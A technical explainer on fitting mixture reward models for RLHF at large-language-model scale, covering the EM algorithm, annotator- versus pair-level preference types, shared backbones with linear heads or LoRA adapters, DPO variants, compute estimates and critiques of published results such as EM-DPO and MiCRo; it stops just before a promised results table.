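# Scaling mixture reward models to large language models with shared backbones and adapters

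## Preference types, mixture reward models and the EM algorithm

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train chat assistants to produce responses that score highly. They train the reward model on comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model until the picked responses tend to get the higher scores.

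Most pipelines fit one reward function to all annotators' choices. A mixture reward model instead assumes that annotators fall into K hidden groups, or preference types, and that members of a type share a reward function. Fitting the model means using the annotators' choices, without any type labels, to estimate the K reward functions and the probability that each annotator belongs to each type.

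The standard tool for fitting a mixture model is expectation-maximization (EM), which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin named in 1977. EM takes little compute on small statistical models. Here, however, each of the K reward functions is a network with billions of parameters, and a single EM step can require running that network over an entire dataset.

### From text to a score, and from scores to a choice

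Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out the usual construction. The transformer layers of a pretrained language model turn the prompt x and the response y into a vector of features φ(x, y), for instance the hidden state at the final token. Those layers are the backbone. Developers remove the output layer that would predict the next word and put a reward head in its place, a small layer that turns the features into a score. In the simplest case the head has one weight per feature:

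r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

The backbone is much larger than the head. LLaMA 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, produces 4,096 features, so a linear head on top of it has 4,096 weights. Training usually updates both together.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices. The probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

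Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.73, and a two-point gap gives it 0.88. Training minimizes the negative log probability of the annotator's choice. If the backbone is frozen and the head is linear, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' feature vectors.

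Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. Each of the K types in a mixture has its own arbitrary zero point, so a score of 2.0 from one type's reward doesn't represent the same satisfaction as a 2.0 from another's.

### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose half of the annotators prefer the short answer by some margin and half prefer the long answer by the same margin. Whatever the margin is, the annotators as a group choose each answer half the time. The best single reward therefore gives both answers the same score, even though every annotator prefers one of them.

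Uneven groups cause a different distortion. In a two-type example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of people like an option one point more than the alternative, and the other 30% like it M points less. With M = 10, the population is on average 2.3 points against the option. But a choice probability can't go below zero however strong the dislike, so the option still wins about 51% of comparisons and the fitted reward favors it. Both results still hold when M is 1,000.

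The single reward therefore reflects how often a response wins comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the idealized case of unlimited comparisons and an unconstrained reward, it ranks responses by Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn rival. This rule favors bland answers and can serve minorities badly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trained a single reward on choices from two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. Its accuracy on the smaller group fell from 70% when the groups were equal in size to 42%, below chance, when the ratio was ten to one.

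Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that a single reward model's loss has a lower bound, however large the network, and that this bound rises as the types' choice probabilities move further apart. The reasoning seems to apply equally to any model that predicts one probability per pair for everyone, including a mixture with no information about who is choosing. Much of the gain from a mixture therefore has to come from working out which type a choice belongs to.

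### Two ways to write the mixture

Type k's reward, rₖ, assigns probability pₖ(i, j) to the choice annotator i made on their j-th pair. This probability is the sigmoid of the difference in scores under rₖ, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The mixture weight wₖ is type k's estimated share.

If the type belongs to the annotator, the log-likelihood of the dataset is

log L = Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ ∏ⱼ pₖ(i, j)

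Inside the logarithm, the formula multiplies the probabilities of all of one person's choices under type k, weights the product by the share of type k, and sums over the types because the person's true type is unknown. The sum is the marginal likelihood of that person's choices. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses this annotator-level form. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, but its users mark clips of robot motion as good or bad instead of comparing pairs.

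If each pair has its own type, the dataset is a flat list of comparisons n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the log-likelihood is

log L = Σₙ log Σₖ wₖ(xₙ) pₖ(n)

This is the pair-level form, which Shen and colleagues use, as do Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025) in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*. The weights can be K constants, or a small gating network can compute them from the prompt, which is why the formula has wₖ(x). Bohne and colleagues note that the gating network can also take facts about the user as input, which restores some information about the person.

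The formulas look alike but use evidence differently. The annotator-level form combines evidence across each person's comparisons, so twenty weakly informative comparisons can together establish someone's type, while the pair-level form treats each comparison separately. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, with fixed weights and one two-way choice per person, the evenly opposed halves described earlier cannot be detected from the data.

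The meaning of "type" also changes, from a kind of person at the annotator level to something closer to a kind of judgment at the pair level. Someone might want brief answers about code and thorough answers about medication, a difference that prompt-dependent weights can capture but a fixed label on the person can't.

The forms also differ in the data they need. The annotator-level form needs a record of who made which choice, and preferably many choices per person. Chidambaram and colleagues further assume that the prompts a person sees are independent of their type. Otherwise, the prompts would provide evidence about the person that the usual formula ignores. The pair-level form doesn't need annotator identities, so it works on any set of comparisons. The choice of form affects the whole system, including which data are worth collecting and how much work it takes to keep the type estimates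 up to date.

### Deriving the E-step and the M-step

Both likelihoods are awkward to maximize directly because the sum inside the logarithm couples the K rewards. EM maximizes a lower bound instead.

Take annotator i, and let Pᵢₖ = ∏ⱼ pₖ(i, j) be the probability of all their choices under type k. Pick any positive numbers γᵢₖ that add up to 1 over the types. By Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms),

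log Σₖ wₖ Pᵢₖ ≥ Σₖ γᵢₖ log(wₖ Pᵢₖ / γᵢₖ)

The E-step picks the γᵢₖ that close the gap. The two sides are equal when wₖ Pᵢₖ / γᵢₖ is the same for every type, and since the γᵢₖ must add up to 1, that leaves one solution:

γᵢₖ = wₖ Pᵢₖ / Σₗ wₗ Pᵢₗ

This is Bayes' rule. The responsibility of type k for annotator i, γᵢₖ, is the posterior probability that the annotator belongs to that type given all their choices.

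The M-step holds the responsibilities fixed and raises the right-hand side, summed over annotators. Apart from a constant, it splits into a piece with the mixture weights and a piece with the rewards. The weights have an exact solution. Maximizing Σᵢ Σₖ γᵢₖ log wₖ, with the wₖ constrained to add up to 1, gives the average responsibility over the N annotators:

wₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ γᵢₖ

For the rewards, the job is to maximize

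Σᵢ Σₖ γᵢₖ Σⱼ log pₖ(i, j)

which is ordinary Bradley-Terry training, except that annotator i's pairs count with weight γᵢₖ in the loss of type k. If the K rewards have no parameters in common, this falls apart into K separate training runs. If they share a backbone, one run has to train them jointly.

The reward term has no closed-form solution for a neural network, so in practice the M-step is some number of gradient steps. After the E-step, the bound equals the log-likelihood at the current parameters, so any update that raises the bound also raises the log-likelihood. EM can still end at a poor local maximum, and where it ends depends on where it starts.

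The algebra is the same for the pair-level form, with every pair treated as an annotator who made one choice. The responsibility of type k for pair n is wₖ(xₙ) pₖ(n) divided by the sum of that quantity over the types. Constant weights are again updated to the average responsibility of each type. A gating network has no such closed-form update, so Bohne and colleagues train it to predict the responsibilities from the prompt.

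EM isn't compulsory. Shen and colleagues run gradient descent directly on the negative log-likelihood, with an extra term that pulls the weights toward uniform so that no single type takes over. Bohne and colleagues warn that direct descent makes the gradients highly unstable. That warning is hard to take at face value, because the gradient of log Σₖ wₖ Pᵢₖ is exactly

Σₖ γᵢₖ ∇ log(wₖ Pᵢₖ)

with the responsibilities computed at the current parameters. So an EM update that takes one gradient step after each fresh E-step is the same update as direct descent. The two part ways only when EM keeps its responsibilities fixed over several steps.

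### One annotator, three choices

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, one that likes brevity and one that likes thoroughness. An annotator has labeled three pairs. The brevity reward gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 to their choices, and the thoroughness reward gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Product | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
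| Brevity type | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.504 | 0.89 |
| Thoroughness type | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.11 |

Both mixture weights are 0.5, so they cancel, and the brevity type's responsibility is 0.504 / (0.504 + 0.060) = 0.89. The next M-step weights all three of this person's pairs by 0.89 in the brevity reward's loss and by 0.11 in the thoroughness reward's loss.

The pair-level form would treat the same data as three unrelated comparisons. With equal weights, the brevity type's responsibilities would be 0.67, 0.58 and 0.75. All three are below 0.89 because each is computed from only one comparison.

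Mixture weights matter when they are very unequal. If only one annotator in ten belonged to the brevity type, that type's responsibility for this person would drop to 0.48, even though the person's choices are 8.4 times as probable under brevity as under thoroughness.

Programs add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, because a product of hundreds of probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store. The E-step then needs only K sums from a person's history, one per type. Computing these sums takes most of the work, because each one requires scoring both responses in every pair the person has labeled.

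### Soft, hard and leaky assignment

The weights of 0.89 and 0.11 are a soft assignment. A hard assignment would place the annotator entirely in the most likely type, so the brevity reward would train on all three pairs at full weight and the thoroughness reward would train on none of them. Hard assignment takes less computation because each pair trains one reward instead of K, but it discards the uncertainty about the annotator's type.

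MaxMin-RLHF makes its hard assignments from the products alone, without mixture weights. In the lopsided case above, this rule assigns the annotator to the brevity type, although the full posterior is slightly higher for the thoroughness type.

With enough labels per person, soft and hard assignments become nearly the same. Three choices favored brevity by 8.4 to 1, so twelve similar choices would favor it by about 5,000 to 1, giving a soft assignment of 0.9998. This certainty may be misleading, because the product treats a person's choices as independent once their type is known, and real people seldom match any of the K rewards exactly. Someone halfway between two types can look certain to belong to one of them merely because they labeled many pairs.

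Kim and colleagues propose a compromise between hard and soft assignment. They worry that hard assignment overfits when a type temporarily has only a few members, and that soft assignment blurs the types together. Their "leaky" M-step gives each annotator weight 1 for the most likely type and a small constant weight ν for every other type. They prove that this procedure never lowers its own version of the EM bound, as long as the mixture weights stay fixed. But because ν is the same for everyone, a person split 51 to 49 between two types gets the same weights as a person split 99 to 1, a difference that soft assignment is meant to capture.

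### Adapters and policies as rewards

A reward function doesn't need a full network of its own. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, a pretrained weight matrix W stays frozen and training learns a correction to it:

W + BA

If W has d rows and m columns, then B is d by r and A is r by m, where the rank r is far smaller than both d and m. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so the adapted network initially behaves exactly like the frozen one. They also scale the correction by a constant divided by r.

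Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank-4 adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer. At that size, a hundred adapted models take about 354 gigabytes, including the shared original, while a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes. The obvious design for a mixture is one frozen backbone with K adapters.

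A reward model doesn't need a reward head either. In RLHF the reward is a means to train a policy, the language model that writes the responses. The usual objective is to maximize expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has drifted from a reference policy π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the known solution of that problem and turn it around, so that the reward appears in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

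r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) is intractable because Z(x) sums over every possible response. But the term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

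The same substitution works inside a mixture. Each type has its own policy πₖ, and β log(πₖ/π_ref) serves as its reward when computing pₖ(i, j). The E-step and M-step stay the same, but fitting now yields K assistants instead of K reward models. Chidambaram and colleagues take this approach in EM-DPO with annotator-level types, while Bohne and colleagues use pair-level types.

Chidambaram and colleagues keep β in their derivation but omit it from the printed algorithm, which amounts to setting it to 1 and could mislead anyone who implements it. If the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 5, the choice probability is 0.62 with β = 0.1 and 0.993 with β = 1. These probabilities are multiplied over a person's whole history, so a difference of this size can determine whether the responsibilities are spread across types or nearly all zeros and ones.

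The method is now complete for a small model, but using it with a large one also requires choosing whether the K rewards share nothing, a backbone, or everything except a small adapter. The responsibilities must also be kept current during training, because each one depends on the scores, under all K rewards, of every pair used to compute it, and every training step changes those scores.

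## A separate full reward model for each type

The simplest design gives each type a complete language model with its own backbone and reward head, and all of its parameters can be trained. The M-step then consists of K separate training runs, and each can use ordinary reward-model training code, modified to accept a weight for each pair. The runs exchange no data until the next E-step, which needs log probabilities from all K models. A developer can therefore train the models simultaneously if there are enough GPUs, or one at a time with the idle models kept on disk.

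Under hard assignment even the weights disappear, and the K runs use K datasets that don't overlap. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study this version. They look for the K rewards that maximize

Σᵢ maxₖ Σⱼ log pₖ(i, j)

which counts each person only under the reward that best explains their choices. Their reason for using types at all is practical: fine-tuning a language model for every person costs too much, but fine-tuning one per cluster of people may not.

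### The cost of five 8-billion-parameter models

To compare the designs, suppose there are five types, each reward model has 8 billion parameters, and 1,000 annotators have labeled 100 pairs each. A prompt and one response together are 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Each pair contains two responses, so the dataset has 1,000 × 100 × 2 × 500 = 100 million tokens.

Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, 2 to compute the score and 4 to compute the gradients. We assume one GPU performs 4×10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the nominal 16-bit peak of an Nvidia H100.

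Memory is the first obstacle. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, counts 16 bytes per parameter for training with Adam, the usual optimizer, in mixed 16-bit and 32-bit precision. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that figure and itemizes it:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy of the weight
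- 8 bytes for the two running averages that Adam keeps

At 8 billion parameters, this comes to 128 GB per type and 640 GB for all five, not counting activations, the intermediate results needed to compute gradients. One 80 GB H100 can't hold the training state for a single type, and eight would hold all five with no room left for activations. Training the types one at a time takes only 128 GB. After training, only the 16-bit weights are needed, which take up 16 GB per type and 80 GB in total.

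| | One type | All five types |
|---|---|---|
| Training state | 128 GB | 640 GB |
| One epoch, soft weights | 4.8×10¹⁸ operations, 3.3 GPU-hours | 2.4×10¹⁹ operations, 17 GPU-hours |
| One epoch, hard assignment, equal types | 9.6×10¹⁷ operations, 0.7 GPU-hours | 4.8×10¹⁸ operations, 3.3 GPU-hours |

With soft weights, every model trains on every pair in each epoch (one pass over the data), so compute grows in proportion to K. Hard assignment uses each pair to train only one model, so the total compute is the same as for a single reward model, whatever K is. When the runs are parallel, unequal types lengthen the wait because the largest type finishes last. If one type has 600 of the 1,000 annotators, its run takes 2 of the 3.3 GPU-hours, and the other four machines finish early.

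A soft M-step could skip every pair with a weight below, say, 0.01. After 100 choices, most people's responsibilities are probably close to 0 or 1, so this would take little more compute than a hard M-step. It would still split annotators between types when their type is in doubt.

None of this is much compute by the standards of language-model training. Five rounds of EM with soft weights, at one epoch per round, take 83 GPU-hours, or about $250 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. That excludes the E-steps, each of which scores the whole dataset under all five models.

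The compute required changes slightly if each type has a DPO policy instead of a reward model. There are then K policies to train, and each implicit reward also needs the log-probability of the response under the reference model. The reference model is fixed and shared by all types, so one pass over the data is enough. In the example, this pass takes 1.1 GPU-hours and produces 200,000 numbers, which take up less than a megabyte and can be reused in every later E-step and M-step. Recomputing them during training increases the compute for each epoch by a third, which adds 5.6 GPU-hours with soft weights, and requires keeping another 16 GB model in memory.

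### Hard assignment with two opposed groups

Chakraborty and colleagues tried hard assignment in 2024 with Tulu2-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. In one experiment, half of the simulated users preferred answers that an elementary school student could follow, and the other half preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could. A second experiment split users between concise and informative answers, and a third between friendly and unfriendly ones. Each experiment had 60 training users, 30 from each group, and 20 more for testing.

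The algorithm starts from two pretrained reward models and alternates between reassigning the users and retraining each model on the users assigned to it. After the fourth iteration, every training user was in the right group, and the results were similar in all three experiments. The trained models then assigned the test users to groups.

So reward models of this size can sort people into types from an imperfect start, at least when the sorting is easy. Here it was about as easy as possible, under four conditions that don't hold for human annotators: the algorithm had the correct number of types, the groups were equally large, everyone in a group followed the same one-sentence instruction, and the two instructions contradicted each other.

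The earlier result that a single reward model falls below chance on a small minority also came from the first pair of groups. The last column below shows the average of the two accuracies, weighted by the groups' sizes in the training data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority | Average weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
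| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority occurs by two to one, when the minority is still a third of the users. The weighted average accuracy is about 69% at both one to one and ten to one, so a developer who checks accuracy on a random sample of the training population wouldn't notice that at ten to one the model gets most of the minority's choices wrong.

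This is a good argument for separate models, but the clustering test used groups of equal size. It doesn't show whether EM would have found the minority when outnumbered ten to one, which is when the minority most needs its own model.

### Soft assignment with four countries

EM-DPO combines soft assignment with full policies. Chidambaram and colleagues first posted it in 2024 and published it in 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. (Bohne and colleagues' Mix-DPO also has a version with fully independent models.)

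The algorithm makes K copies of a supervised fine-tuned model, which has been trained on example answers but not yet on comparisons. The original stays frozen as the reference for all K copies. Each mixture weight starts at 1/K. Each round then runs one annotator-level E-step and K weighted DPO fits.

If every policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, training cannot separate the types. Each copy has an implicit reward of zero for every response, so every choice has probability 0.5 under every type. All responsibilities then equal 1/K, and all K policies train on the same data with the same weights. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by taking their first assignments from k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The printed pseudocode omits this step, so anyone implementing the method from it needs to add it.

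Their main test uses GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion polls. They simulated 1,500 training annotators, with 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each annotator answered 32 questions by drawing an answer from their country's poll results, and a random other option became the rejected response, which gave 48,000 pairs in total. The base model was Mistral 7B v0.3.

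Chidambaram and colleagues compare EM-DPO with three alternatives. Vanilla DPO trains one policy on everyone. Cluster DPO groups people once, by the text of the answers they preferred, and then trains a policy for each group. True Label DPO uses people's real countries, which EM-DPO is not given. For each country, they report results for the policy that suits it best. The reward margin is the average gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers, and accuracy is how often the chosen answer gets the higher implicit reward.

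| Margin / accuracy | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | 0.853 / 71.0% | 1.474 / 71.5% | 1.558 / 74.7% | 1.617 / 76.7% |
| Cluster DPO | 0.750 / 70.2% | 1.228 / 71.8% | 1.307 / 74.7% | 1.163 / 76.5% |
| True Label DPO | 0.733 / 70.3% | 1.302 / 74.0% | 1.233 / 73.8% | 1.183 / 77.9% |
| Vanilla DPO | 0.613 / 68.1% | 1.139 / 73.2% | 1.187 / 75.4% | 1.187 / 75.4% |

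EM-DPO's margins are 29% to 39% larger than vanilla DPO's. Its accuracy is higher in Britain and Pakistan and lower in Indonesia and Mexico, and the four-country averages are 73.5% for EM-DPO and 73.0% for vanilla DPO. If each accuracy figure comes from 256 examples, the evaluation size given in the appendix, its standard error is nearly 3 percentage points, which is about as large as the biggest accuracy difference between the two methods.

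Margins can grow without any change in how a policy ranks responses. For example, doubling every implicit reward doubles the margin but leaves the accuracy unchanged. Reporting the best of several policies also favors methods that have more than one.

EM-DPO even beats True Label DPO on margins in all four countries. Chidambaram and colleagues take this as a sign that it finds structure that the country labels miss, but the larger margins could also come from extra training. EM-DPO ran five iterations, each with a one-epoch fit, so its policies had more training if each fit continued from the previous one. More training would raise the margins and do little for accuracy, which is the pattern in the table.

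The dataset may also be poorly suited to showing gains in accuracy. Even with the right labels, True Label DPO averages 74.0%, only one point above a single policy. A randomly picked option is often one that few people in any country would choose, so rejecting it takes no knowledge of the country. I expect a benchmark where the rejected answer is another country's favorite would separate the methods better.

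The appendix also provides a check on the example above. One DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight H100s, or 2 GPU-hours for 48,000 pairs. Under the example's assumptions, the same number of pairs would take 1.6 GPU-hours at 500 tokens per response. The actual run took longer even though poll questions are probably shorter, so real runs are somewhat less efficient than the example. If a run means one fit of one policy, four policies and five iterations take 40 GPU-hours. The experiments used RMSprop, which keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. In the example, this would save 32 GB per type.

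### Too little data for a rare type

In the cost example, a type with 20% of the annotators has 20,000 pairs, and a type with 1% has 1,000. The rare type's model still has 8 billion parameters, and the pairs from the other 990 annotators don't help train it. Using soft weights makes little difference, because those annotators' pairs have weights near zero for the rare type.

Much of that lost data would have been useful. A reward model has to learn that an answer should address the question, that the arithmetic should be right and that the code should run. People who disagree about length or tone mostly agree about these things, but each separate model has to learn them from the choices of its own type's members alone.

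Park and colleagues prove a bound that captures part of the trade-off. As the number of clusters grows, the error from grouping different people together falls, but the error from estimating more rewards with the same data rises. They also show that learning one reward per person takes far more data when the rewards have no common representation. With 1,000 people and 4,096 features, separate linear rewards have about 4.1 million parameters in total, compared with about 51,000 if everyone shares a projection of the features down to 10 dimensions.

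That saving disappears when there are only five types. Five separate linear rewards have 20,480 parameters, while a shared five-dimensional projection with five small heads has 20,505. Both counts treat the backbone's features as fixed, so they leave out the more likely benefit of sharing in a large model, which is that everyone's data can improve those features.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models of every size they tried were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Making four passes over the same comparisons did not improve on a single pass, but using four times as many comparisons helped a lot.

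Newer models seem to learn something from smaller datasets. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained all the parameters of reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and stood in for the true preferences. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and measured how much the score given by the large model improved. The highest improvement grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

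Applied to the cost example, that curve gives the following shares of the total gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

| Share of annotators | Pairs | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 85% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 60% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 38% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10% |

These numbers are rough. The labels came from one consistent judge, the models were smaller than 8 billion parameters, and a plain logarithm fits the smallest model's results almost as well, though it gives similar shares. Still, the curve is flat enough that splitting the data among five equal types does less harm than one might fear, but the 1% type suffers badly.

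A pooled model wouldn't match the first row for each type, because some of its 100,000 labels contradict that type's preferences. Whether a separate model is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the types disagree. In Chakraborty and colleagues' ten-to-one case, the pooled model ranked more than half of the minority's pairs wrongly, so even a weak separate model could improve on it. A rare type that agrees with everyone else on nine pairs out of ten would probably do better with the pooled model.

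Scarce data also limits how hard a developer can optimize against a reward. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the limit on a policy's divergence from its reference should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimizing past that limit risks exploiting the reward model's errors. A policy for the 1% type should therefore stay closer to the reference than a policy for the 20% type, so using the same β for every type is hard to justify.

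There is little evidence from real annotators. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used 21 workers' comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They learned a vector for each worker, split the workers into two groups by those vectors, and trained a separate reward model for each group from GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open language model. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices, against 52.1% for one model trained on all 21 workers. All three accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper also doesn't give the pooled model's accuracy on each group separately, so the gaps of 1.1 and 0.6 points could come from one group being easier to predict.

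A developer can partly remedy this by training one reward model on everyone's comparisons and then starting all K models from it, with initial assignments that differ enough to make the models diverge. The rare type's model then starts with what the pooled model learned from the whole population about correct and relevant answers. It also starts with the majority's preferences, which training on the rare type's own 1,000 pairs has to correct.

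## One shared backbone with a reward head for each type

If all K reward models start from the same pooled model, much of what they contain stays similar, and training K copies of it is wasteful. A cheaper design keeps one backbone for everyone and gives each type only a reward head:

rₖ(x, y) = ηₖ · φ(x, y)

All types share the features φ(x, y), and ηₖ holds type k's weights, one per feature. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) uses this layout to combine several estimates of one reward and gives its size as M + kL parameters, where M is the number of parameters in the backbone, k is the number of heads, and L is the number of parameters in each head. In the example with an 8-billion-parameter backbone, five heads of 4,096 parameters each add 20,480 parameters, so a five-type model is hardly larger than a single reward model.

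The cost of fitting it depends mostly on whether training also changes the backbone.

### Fitting heads on stored features

With a frozen backbone, a response's features never change, so a developer can run the backbone over the dataset once, save the results and do the rest of the work without the language model. In the cost example, this pass takes 1.6×10¹⁸ operations, or 1.1 GPU-hours, and produces 200,000 vectors of 4,096 two-byte numbers, which take up 1.6 GB. Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in score, the developer can halve the storage to 0.8 GB by keeping one vector per pair, dₙ, equal to the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's.

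The M-step for type k then minimizes

−Σₙ γₙₖ log sigmoid(ηₖ · dₙ) + (λ/2)‖ηₖ‖²

Here γₙₖ is type k's responsibility for the annotator who labeled pair n, or for the pair itself in the pair-level form. The second term penalizes large weights. Fitting each of the K heads is a separate logistic regression with weighted examples.

The problem is also convex, which the matrix of second derivatives shows:

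Σₙ γₙₖ pₙₖ(1 − pₙₖ) dₙdₙᵀ + λI

where pₙₖ is the probability that head k assigns to choice n. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, gives the same matrix for a single head, without the responsibilities. None of the coefficients is negative, so the loss curves upward in every direction, and with λ above zero it has exactly one minimum. Standard solvers can get as close to that minimum as the developer likes, whereas the M-step for a full network is just some number of gradient steps.

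The penalty matters most for rare types. A type with 1% of the annotators has 1,000 pairs and 4,096 weights, so its head can almost always fit any set of choices on those pairs perfectly. Without a penalty, the weights keep growing, the head assigns probabilities near 1 to its current members' choices, and the next E-step keeps those members in the type whether or not they belong there. In the example, this can happen to any type with fewer than about 4% of the annotators. Testing several values of λ on held-out choices takes little compute and helps guard against this.

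In the E-step, multiplying the 100,000 × 4,096 matrix of feature differences by a 4,096 × 5 matrix of heads gives every pair's score difference under every type. This takes about 4 billion operations, compared with 8×10¹⁸ to run five separate 8-billion-parameter models over the same data. Adding up the log probabilities of each annotator's 100 choices then gives the responsibilities. An ordinary processor can do all of this in about a second.

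Convexity holds only while the responsibilities are fixed, so EM can still end at a poor local maximum. But each run takes little compute instead of at least 83 GPU-hours, so a developer can try hundreds of initial assignments and several values of K, and keep the fit that best predicts held-out choices.

These savings don't apply to DPO. A policy's output head predicts every token of the response, so it needs features at every token instead of one vector per response. Storing features for all 100 million tokens in the example would take about 820 GB. The M-step is also no longer convex, because the DPO loss contains the difference between two log probabilities that are each concave in the head's weights.

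### What a linear head can't express

On a frozen backbone, types can differ only in how they weight features that the backbone already computes. If two responses have the same features, every type scores them equally. If only one feature tracks length, a linear head can favor longer or shorter answers, but not medium ones. A single linear head can represent someone who wants brief answers about code and thorough ones about medication only if the features include something like "long and about medication". Large language models compute many such combinations, so how much a linear head misses in practice is an empirical question. A small multilayer head on the same stored features could express more, but fitting it would no longer be a convex problem.

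*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared small reward models trained on stored features with full language models trained on the same comparisons. The features came from Gemma 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. On 10,000 comparisons, a three-layer network took 33 seconds to train and evaluate on an older GPU, compared with 4,755 seconds for Gemma 2B with a low-rank adapter. The 33 seconds exclude computing the features, which only has to be done once.

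The small models consistently matched the full ones on harmlessness comparisons. On helpfulness comparisons, they did as well or better when labels were few or noisy, but fell behind as the labels became cleaner and more numerous. This pattern is encouraging for rare types, which have few labels. It also suggests that a common type with 60,000 clean pairs would gain from a backbone that can adapt, although the experiments stopped at 10,000.

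The choice of backbone matters at least as much. *RewardUQ* used models from the Qwen 3 family to compare heads on fixed features with methods that also adapt the backbone. Heads on a general-purpose Qwen 3 model did worse than an ensemble of low-rank adapters. The heads improved greatly on a Qwen 3 model already trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons, where a single linear head achieved the best results in most settings. The score used rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones, so it doesn't measure accuracy alone.

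That result is about predicting one shared reward, but a mixture also needs features that distinguish the types. Training on pooled comparisons strengthens features that predict the average choice. When annotators are evenly split on whether they prefer longer responses, pooled training does little to strengthen the length feature and could even weaken it. A reward-model backbone may therefore capture what people agree on very well but capture less of what separates the types. Before fitting any mixture, a developer can check this by training a linear head to predict a contested property, such as length or formality, from the stored features.

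### MiCRo: linear heads on a frozen reward model

MiCRo, which won an Outstanding Paper award at EMNLP 2025, is the main test of this design with hidden types. To build it, Shen and colleagues froze GRM-Llama3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and trained K linear heads on top. A gating network with one layer of 128 units computes the mixture weights from the prompt. Training took up to four hours on four Nvidia RTX A6000 GPUs. Most of that time probably went into running the frozen backbone, since the heads need little arithmetic.

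The types here are attributes of responses, not groups of people. The HelpSteer2 dataset covers five attributes, including correctness and verbosity, and the RPR dataset covers nine, including clarity, creativity and humor. Shen and colleagues turned each attribute's ratings into comparisons, left out the pairs on which every attribute agreed, and mixed the rest together without indicating which attribute each came from. This gave 23,500 training comparisons from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR. The same two responses can appear in these comparisons with opposite labels.

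They trained five heads on HelpSteer2 and ten on RPR, tested every head on every attribute, took the best head's score for each attribute, and averaged those scores. The ensemble below has the same number of heads, but each trains on all the data with equal weight. The figures for constant mixture weights are approximate, calculated from the reported relative gains.

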